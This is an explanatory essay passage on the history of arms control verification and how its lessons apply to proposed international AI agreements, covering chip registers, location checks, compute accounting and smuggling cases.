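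Satellites became harder to control as they became more useful. In the 1960s American analysts could tell scientific satellites from possible weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could approach and dock with others, which meant they could be used to sabotage satellites as well as repair them. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans, who called it a civilian vehicle, could not prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that inspections could disclose too much about American satellites.

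The administration had another reason to object, because it was developing missile defences and a ban on anti-satellite weapons could have restricted the tests. The 1978–79 talks are better evidence for the theory, because they stalled while the same two governments were completing SALT II.

### Where the scores leave room for judgement

The code book lists the features to consider but has no formula for weighing them, so two careful researchers could score the same technology differently. The predictions are also flexible. Vaynman and Volpe expected states to accept intrusive inspections of technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had no inspections, yet they count it as strong support because it banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons, and use is easier to observe than production.

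Chemical technology and modern biotechnology are a harder test of the theory. They have the same scores because, in both fields, military and civilian work look alike, the weapons have a small role in the armed forces, and large civilian industries use the technology. Yet states accepted intrusive inspections for chemical weapons and none for biological ones. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to industry. Chemical companies were used to government inspectors, and by the 1990s their mature processes held relatively few valuable secrets. Biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries and strongly opposed inspections. Their explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from the scores. Vaynman and Volpe had to study each debate to decide whether military or commercial secrecy mattered more before they could say which outcome the theory predicted.

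### A model of what inspectors learn

Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their arms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that even a state that means to comply may refuse inspections, because they also expose its vulnerabilities. They find the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to limits, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

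In their model, one state can arm and the other tries to detect it. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm secretly. The second can reward restraint with a more generous settlement of their disputes, or respond to arming with an arms race or an attack. If we leave out the model's discount for future gains, the first state will not cheat secretly as long as

[p + d × (1 − p)] × reward ≥ p × gain − cost

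Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and d is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The reward is what the first state would lose if the deal collapsed, the gain is the benefit it would get from new weapons, and the cost is that of the attempt. The expression in brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, because the model assumes that successful arming becomes known at once.

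Suppose p is 20%, the reward is 10, the gain is 25 and the cost is 1. The right-hand side is then 4, so cheating must have at least a 40% chance of being discovered, which requires d to be at least 25%. If satellites and spies already bring d to 25%, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, but if they bring it only to 10%, the first state has to admit inspectors.

The second condition is that inspections must not endanger that state. If raising d above 60% would reveal so much that the other state would rather attack than keep the deal, any level of inspection between 25% and 60% works. If the danger begins at 20%, no level is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, so no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would therefore always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

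### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman apply the model to three rivalries that together account for almost 40% of the world's arms spending over two centuries. The first is between the great powers after the First World War, which agreed to limit only warships. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, because conscripts and civilian aircraft could quickly be turned to military use. France insisted on inspections. Britain resisted them because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen and made its promise to defend France less credible.

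The second test is the Cold War, where Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of the 1964 freeze and the success of SALT I to improvements in satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that better satellites mattered little and that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. Both changes happened in the same years, when the Soviet Union was also catching up with the American missile force and so had more reason to accept limits. Comparing the two negotiations therefore cannot separate these causes.

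The talks on intermediate-range missiles are more informative, because the United States changed its proposal on inspections. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, it demanded access "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. In the second round it proposed placing inspectors at a single plant and using a sensor that would not reveal the design of permitted missiles, the approach later used at Votkinsk.

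The third test is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam personally, so interviewing its staff could have helped his opponents kill him. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials discussed this danger. American officials mostly interpreted Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

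This explains Iraq's behaviour well. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the conflict between inspection and security, the United States could have satisfied itself about Iraq's weapons and the war would not have happened. That is doubtful, since the inspectors' reports before the invasion did not change the American decision.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a purpose rule much like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectorate and no list of agents with tonnage thresholds. Such thresholds would mean little for living organisms, because a laboratory could keep a harmless amount of bacteria and grow it into a large stock within days. Inspectors can balance a plutonium account partly because the amount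 of plutonium does not grow in this way.

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention deliberately left out verification. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, and effective inspections would have had to cover a great many laboratories and companies. The United States had little reason to insist because it had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme, saw little military value in such weapons, and assumed that the Soviet government had few incentives to cheat. But the Soviet Union breached the treaty by investing heavily in biological weapons, in ways that other countries found hard to detect. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that having no treaty might have been better. This is hard to judge because nobody knows how many other states would have built biological weapons without the ban.

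A later attempt to add a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. Member states returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. By late August 2026 the group had settled or nearly settled 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft includes an almost complete text on what future talks about verification should cover, but inspections are still a long way off. An Italian ambassador warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, lists the group's final session for 7 to 11 December 2026.

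### Oversight in 128 agreements

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, built by researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden. About 60 students, researchers and arms control professionals analysed the database over two days in April 2026, so their findings are preliminary.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, inspectors have the right to check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50, are at the lowest level, which has no oversight.

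The 40% figure is a share of agreements, not of all regulated weapons as the team's heading says, so a pact about a few gunboats on a lake counts as much as the NPT. Nor does it mean that 40% of agreements are unverifiable, because an agreement without formal oversight may still be easy to check, as the naval treaties were.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using features such as the number of inspection methods and the depth of access. START I scored 58.69, the Iran nuclear deal 48.82 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. But the scores depend on weights the team chose, and the method tends to give complicated treaties higher scores. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17.35, although it gives observers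 access to every part of the continent at any time. It needs few procedures because it bans all military bases and weapons tests there.

The database also shows who does the checking. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 verification provisions. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 provisions. International bodies have a larger role in treaties with many members and carry out nine of the 13 challenge inspections the treaties provide for. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, finds that all ten clauses protecting satellites and other national technical means from interference are in two-party treaties.

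### Whether interests and power explain more

A simpler explanation for the results so far might be that governments verify what they want to verify, or what they can force others to accept, and that technology matters little. After the First World War, for example, the victors sent inspectors to check that Germany's roughly 7,000 factories were not making banned arms. Many had machines that could produce both weapons and civilian goods, and one company made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had to keep returning without warning. Industrial machinery is widely used, and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, so the theory predicts that a state would refuse such inspections. Germany could not refuse because it had lost the war.

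The timing of agreements also points to politics. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although missiles had not become harder to inspect and satellites had improved. Domestic politics can also be decisive. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) recounts how President Trump announced at a National Rifle Association meeting in 2019 that the United States would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opposition succeeds mainly because governments cannot agree on inspections strict enough to satisfy sceptics. That explanation does not fit the Arms Trade Treaty, which has no inspectors and covers sales rather than arsenals.

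Interests and power alone do not easily explain why the same governments limited one weapon while failing to limit another. The great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft, and the superpowers signed SALT II while their anti-satellite talks were failing. These governments may have wanted some limits more than others, but British cabinet papers and declassified American documents show that officials raised the verification problem in private, where they had less reason to use it as an excuse.

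Technology seems to explain the form of verification better than its timing. It explains why states could watch battleships from a distance but needed inspectors inside enrichment plants, but not why Soviet political leaders changed their minds about inspections in the 1980s. By then they had concluded that the armed forces opposed inspections largely to hide bureaucracy and incompetence, and that letting inspectors in would do little to weaken the country.

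## A draft AI treaty built on counting chips

Vaynman and Volpe left semiconductors out of their study because states had had little reason to limit them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, now want governments to limit them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until it is safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The draft bans most training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restricts research into better methods, but most of its inspections start from a list of chips.

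An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training and running a model. The draft measures all chips against Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Companies usually mount eight such chips in a server. A large data centre is a building with thousands of servers, cooling, a power supply and a fast network that lets the chips share one computation.

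### Which chips the draft covers

The regulated object is the *covered chip cluster*, any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. Three ordinary H100 servers in one building form a covered cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to report anything.

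Scher and colleagues based the limit on what an owner could do with unmonitored chips. They estimate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. An unregistered owner could therefore train small models, but a banned training run would be impractically slow. Unlike a simple count of centrifuges, a limit measured in H100-equivalents also accounts for newer, faster hardware.

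A limit this low is hard to enforce. Data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find from their size, power lines and heat, and intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 could be found this way, and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. Each government would have to search its own country for the smaller clusters using sales records, interviews and tips from whistleblowers, and other governments would have to judge whether it had searched honestly.

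### Inventory, transfers and destruction

Article V gives each state 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Owners keep their chips. Most large data centres stay where they are under monitoring, while clusters of fewer than about 1,000 H100-equivalents move to a monitored site, where their owners can use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

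Within the same 120 days, each state sends a register to the treaty's agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the network connections between them. The state updates the register at least every 90 days.

The 120-day deadline is probably too short. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. An honest government could therefore be in breach on day 121, and other governments could not easily tell its delay from concealment.

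States must give the agency 14 days' notice and get its approval before moving any AI chips. Inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until its owner destroys it under supervision and the agency receives a certificate. Nobody may sell its parts without permission. The JCPOA had a similar rule for failed centrifuges.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for each article:

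| Provision of the draft | Precedents they cite |
|---|---|
| Inventory and register | Lists of capital ships in the Washington Naval Treaty (1922); START I's exchange of coordinates and site plans |
| Keeping AI chips apart from other computers | START I's ban on placing ICBMs at space-launch sites |
| Inspections, notice of transfers, supervised destruction | START I's inspections; the 97 declared chemical weapons plants; IAEA monitoring of declared nuclear facilities |
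| Production monitoring | Inspectors at missile factory gates under the INF Treaty; IAEA safeguards |
| Limits on sales to states outside the treaty | The NPT and CWC; Cold War export controls; the Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Continuous checks at data centres | IAEA cameras and seals; START I telemetry; resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants |
| Challenge inspections | The CWC |

They add that a precedent shows that states can adopt a measure, not that the measure will work. The closest precedent for the chip register is the JCPOA's inventory of centrifuge rotors, though they do not cite it for that purpose. The IAEA could not restore that inventory after monitoring stopped.

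The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council blocks it. The draft instead requires the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The inspected state also has to approve the inspectors.

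Sensitive sites such as military data centres may also receive fewer foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. This makes the draft easier for governments to accept, but a government that wanted to break the treaty would probably do so at such a site.

### Monitoring the factories

Under Article VI, the agency coordinates monitoring of every new AI chip from the factory to its installation in a declared cluster. Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Parties may normally sell chips to each other but not to states outside the treaty. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter, because a chip lasts only a few years but a factory can produce new ones for much longer.

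The AI chip supply chain is narrow enough to make counting chips plausible. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Taiwan could not easily join the treaty as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites through an agreement with the United States.

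For the coalition as a whole, the account would resemble the one that American inspectors kept for mobile missiles at Votkinsk:

chips now = chips at the start + production − chips destroyed

Like the missile account, the chip count depends on the opening figure being correct and on there being no secret factory. A new chip factory would be difficult to build and even more difficult to hide. But China already has its own chip industry, so the agency would need access to Chinese plants as well as TSMC's.

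### Chips, uranium, centrifuges and launchers

| | Uranium and plutonium | Centrifuges | Launchers | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Bomb material is hard to make | Few states make them | Hundreds on each side | Few factories, but millions of chips |
| Detectability | Radiation and dust | Dust, once they have held uranium | Satellites can see silos | Heat and power use, if many run together |
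| Identifiers | Only on containers and fuel assemblies | Numbered rotors under the JCPOA | Known coordinates, numbered missiles | Serial numbers, and secret keys in some models |
| Reuse | None after fission | For years | Possible, but silos are slow to reload | For several years |
| Civilian use | Fuel for power stations | Making that fuel | Almost none | Very wide |
| Existing stock | In the IAEA's accounts for most states | Iran's total unknown since 2021 | Last declared in 2022 | No international register |

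Chips are most like centrifuges. They emit no telltale radiation, so a border guard with a detector could find plutonium in a lorry but not a crate of chips. They also leave no dust for inspectors to find years later. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so running 10,000 of them takes a substantial electricity supply, 7 megawatts before cooling, but chips in storage draw no power.

Some chips have an advantage over the other objects because inspectors can verify their identity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a feasibility study of 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms, describes how Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory. An inspector could send the chip a random number and check that it returned the number correctly signed, which a dummy could not do.

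### What a register limits

Suppose a state registers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run achieves 40% of their top speed. In 100 days they would do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. This is about 35 times the draft's limit for a training run. Because chips, like centrifuges, can be reused, the same 10,000 could repeat this run more than three times a year.

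The register lets inspectors calculate the most computation the declared chips could do. Running at full speed for a year, 10,000 of them could perform at most about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations. But the register, like a count of centrifuges, does not show what the machines have done, so inspectors would need separate checks on what the chips compute.

The upper limit also excludes any chips missing from the register. If a state declared a million chips and left out another 1%, the missing 10,000 could do the whole calculation above. Scher and colleagues use this point against proposals to track only new chips. The danger depends on how many chips are outside the system, not on their share of the total, so the old stock matters even though new production may soon dwarf it. They estimate that 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days and 100 would take 117 days.

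Better training methods would make the limit less protective even if the register were complete. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold each year. To keep the same margin of safety, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. This is one reason the draft also restricts research, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than data centres.

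### What smuggling shows about the missing chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives some evidence of how well governments can track them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is ten times the size of the cluster in the calculation above. The uncertainty is just as troubling, because an inspector checking a Chinese declaration would not know to within several hundred thousand how many chips to expect.

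Recent prosecutions suggest that the trade is large and uses ordinary companies. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting at least $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. At the draft's price, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s, though newer chips cost more. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 servers containing the newer B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the case involves about 1,000 chips, over 60 times as many as the draft would leave unmonitored. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner in another case. The courts may reject some of these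 accusations.

Many of the alleged routes pass through third countries. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes relabelled goods, seemingly legitimate companies and transit points in Southeast Asia. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The draft's transfer rule would require notice of every such move between parties. It would also remove much of the reason for smuggling into China, because a Chinese company could lawfully own chips in a monitored facility.

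Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, notes that illegal exports have apparently continued even though the United States has relaxed its limits. Chips already in China are another difficulty, because their owners would have to declare goods they had obtained illegally. Scher and colleagues propose paying owners to hand over their chips or keep them at monitored sites. Payment would probably help with companies but not with a government that wanted a secret reserve.

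Fake equipment can mislead an inspector who only counts chips. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the accused in the Super Micro case allegedly used it to deceive an American inspector. Requiring each chip to sign a random number would expose a dummy, but not a real chip borrowed from another site for the day. Inspectors would therefore also need to visit several sites at once, as the IAEA does with reactors.

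### Checking a chip's location

Between visits, inspectors could use the speed of light to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. An owner can delay the answer but not speed it up. A chip registered in Singapore but running in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

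Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a few dozen servers would be enough and the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has security features that could support the system. Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term, but thinks hardware that strongly resists tampering still needs research.

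This check works only if the chip is switched on, online and running the right software. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse the update and that a determined government could probably defeat the security of current chips. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also have another device in Singapore respond in its place. Location checks should be useful against smugglers, who want to resell working chips with ordinary software support, but a state could keep its hidden chips offline. If a registered chip stopped responding, inspectors would at least know which site to visit.

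### Whether nuclear inspectors have managed similar problems

Baker argued in 2023 that certain preparations could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to levels that states had managed in nuclear arms control. The claim covers only training that needs large numbers of specialised chips, and Baker assumes that the chips contain mechanisms to help inspectors. Baker considers three main obstacles: secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent.

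Nearly all states have disclosed where their civilian nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases. A government that accepted this could presumably disclose its data centres too. Baker's rough calculations suggest that chip inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors, and governments would once have regarded unannounced visits as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty.

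The argument depends on two conditions, which Baker calls "tall orders". Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend quickly once they had the political will.

One weakness is that Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if any nuclear agreement dealt with something similar. New START inspectors protected warhead designs, and the IAEA monitors a huge civilian industry, but neither had to do both. An AI treaty would have to protect military and commercial secrets in the same buildings. By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, AI chips would probably belong with cyber weapons and modern satellites, in the group where states have reached only one agreement, which has no inspectors. Baker's first condition directly addresses the secrecy problem,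 because an inspection that revealed only whether the owner was complying would expose much less.

Other objections concern the comparison itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics in this literature note that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Some also doubt that an agency could keep up with such fast-changing software. The CWC partly answers the point about companies, since it brought thousands of private plants under inspection. Scher and colleagues concede the point about governments and say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

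A more serious objection to a treaty based on chips is that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but a stolen or published model is a file that people can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, but registering chips cannot recover copies that people already have.

Hatz replies that the nuclear comparison can be useful even if the resemblance isn't close. It supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even finding that a nuclear method would not work for AI is useful. This is a good reason to study the old treaties, but Baker's conclusion holds only if chips resemble nuclear objects in the ways that matter to inspectors.

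Ansari's study tests that resemblance from the engineering side, with mixed results. The mechanisms most important to a treaty, such as meters inside chips, are the least developed. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough chips contained them. By then chipmaking may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require such features in every new chip. Ansari estimates that this leverage will be lost between about 2032 and 2036.

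Training may also spread across many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The draft would cover this because it counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. But such clusters would be hard to find, since 625 sites with 16 chips each would hold 10,000 chips without any single site exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues would ban research into such methods. It is still unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones.

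The study is more encouraging about counting chips than its overall conclusion suggests. Ansari rates physical inspection and basic power monitoring as usable now and a chip registry as achievable in the near term. Most of the immature mechanisms concern what the chips compute. Ansari proposes holding chips to the standard that the IAEA applies to its seals, which allows for the possibility of tampering as long as it leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Even a state with excellent laboratories could not easily alter thousands of chips one by one, although it might insert a hidden weakness at the factory.

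Baker's second condition, an early and incomplete system, therefore looks more attainable than the first. Governments could start by registering new chips as they leave the factory, which would stop the number of unknown chips from growing. Old chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so the gap in the opening count might gradually close, which would not happen with plutonium. That holds only if training methods do not improve too quickly. If they became three times as efficient each year, a hidden chip that survived for five years could do the work of 243 chips using today's methods.

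## An AI agreement built on declaring training runs

A register of chips shows how much computation a state could do, but not what the state has used the chips for. An agreement could instead regulate training runs, the computations that produce AI models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance every training run above a set number of operations on covered chips, and accept monitoring of it. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses the case to work out what the two governments would have to see and what else they would learn by looking. He names no threshold and does not offer the case as a treaty text.

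The agreement would not limit the size of a training run. Each side would get early notice of the other's next large model, which could spare it a costly emergency response to a surprise. Daley thinks the agreement makes sense only if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. A government that expected its lead to decide the contest would weaken its position by announcing its runs, so it would have little reason to join.

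### What monitors would see

National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A technical secretariat run by both countries would receive narrowly defined reports, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences. Other countries that host chips or cloud services would have to cooperate.

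| What monitors observe | What it shows about compliance | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and network connections | The largest run the chips could carry out | How fast a state can mobilise computing power, and where its bottlenecks are |
| Utilisation | How much computation the chips did | The rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and how often its machines fail |
| Workload | Whether the chips were training a model, and how large the run was | How a laboratory organises its most valuable process, and which sites do national security work |

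Monitors cannot tell what chips are being used for from inventory and utilisation figures alone. Ten thousand chips running at full load for 100 days might be training one very large model, training fifty small ones or answering customers' questions. To tell these uses apart, monitors also need information about the workload, which is the information laboratories have the most reason to hide.

### Daley's three warnings

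One of three warnings Daley draws from the history of arms control is that evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. This problem is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory, and it is acute for AI because the same computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Better monitoring can also mean better spying. Software that can find an undeclared training run in a mass of chip records can find other information in them too, especially if analysts combine the records with satellite images, hiring data and scientific papers. A government also has to consider what a rival with more capable AI might extract from stored records years later.

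Technical evidence does not determine how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismology. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. A threshold for training runs would raise similar questions about how large an undeclared run the verification system must detect, with what probability, and how soon. Opponents of the agreement could always point to a run that it might miss.

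Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Critics at home cite the doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of espionage. This is plausible, but reciprocity can also weaken demands for stricter checks. Monitoring would apply to both sides, so each government would limit what it asked of the other to protect its own secrets, as the United States did in the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

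### Filterability

Daley's main remedy is *filterability*. A filterable system separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by the inspectors to ignore the other information would not be enough.

An information barrier protects sensitive data during the inspection of a single warhead in a single room. A training agreement would need the same protection for thousands of machines that report all year. One report that a data centre stayed below the threshold reveals almost nothing, but a year of daily reports could show when a laboratory starts its large experiments. Engineers would therefore have to test how much information leaks over many queries and in combination with other data.

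Nobody has shown that filterability can work against a determined state, and Daley calls it conjecture. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which fall far short of a whole inspection system. Rules for the official channel also cannot limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments fix their positions. An international group of scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban, and he thinks an AI counterpart would have to work in much shorter cycles.

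### Accounting for chip-hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, much as nuclear inspectors do. The first is to check that declared uses of large-scale computing are what the operator says they are (correctness). The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres (completeness).

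*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes *compute accounting* for known data centres. The operator records what its chips do, and inspectors verify the record. The operator must then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and a data centre can do 3.5 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. If inspectors confirm how 95% of its chip-hours were used, the other 5% could have done at most 1.75 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. But six such data centres would have 1.05 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations between them, enough for an undeclared run if they could work together. Like the material unaccounted for at a reprocessing plant, the unexplained remainder grows with throughput, while the amount needed for a violation stays the same.

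Inspectors could test the record by repeating parts of the work. During training, operators regularly save copies of the partly trained model. An inspector could choose a random stretch between two consecutive copies, repeat the computation, and compare the result with the later copy. If a run had 10,000 stretches and 1% of the records were false, repeating 300 random stretches would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. The check would take 3% of the original computation, which is a lot of computing for the largest runs. It would also need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the model, and Scher and Thiergart think such a place would be hard to create.

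A simpler method applies to chips that an operator says it uses only to run finished models. In a large training run, groups of chips exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips answering users mostly send text. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but restrict the connection between that group and other chips. The group could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, so the method does well on filterability. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

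### Six layers and their readiness

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six largely independent ways of detecting violations, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but states may not trust the suppliers |
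| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | Some could go onto existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and analysts compare the total with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a trusted data centre |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
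| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Fairly simple, but depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | Already in use, but hard for others to verify |

The three layers that are closest to ready all depend on people. They have worked before, as when Hussein Kamel's flight from Iraq led his government to disclose its crash programme, but inspectors cannot count on defections. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they studied needed years of development, though they estimated that one device, a secure processor attached to an AI chip, could be designed and tested in under two years. They argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. That may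 be true, but more access also brings back the espionage problem.

As with hidden uranium and hidden centrifuges, the layers would not be fully independent in practice, because the same government controls the buildings, the power meters and the staff.

Declarations also need somebody to receive them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. Krawec rates a full hardware inventory for each data centre as having low feasibility, because no international body has the power to demand one. Krawec rates a public database of company announcements, scientific papers and shipping records much higher, because researchers could build it without any government's consent. It could reveal contradictions in a declaration, but it could not show what a cluster had computed.

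### How a compute threshold ages

The Chemical Weapons Convention selects factories for routine inspection by the tonnes they handle, and Daley's agreement would select training runs by their number of operations. Both numbers are proxies for danger. A well-designed training run can produce a more capable model than a larger, wasteful one.

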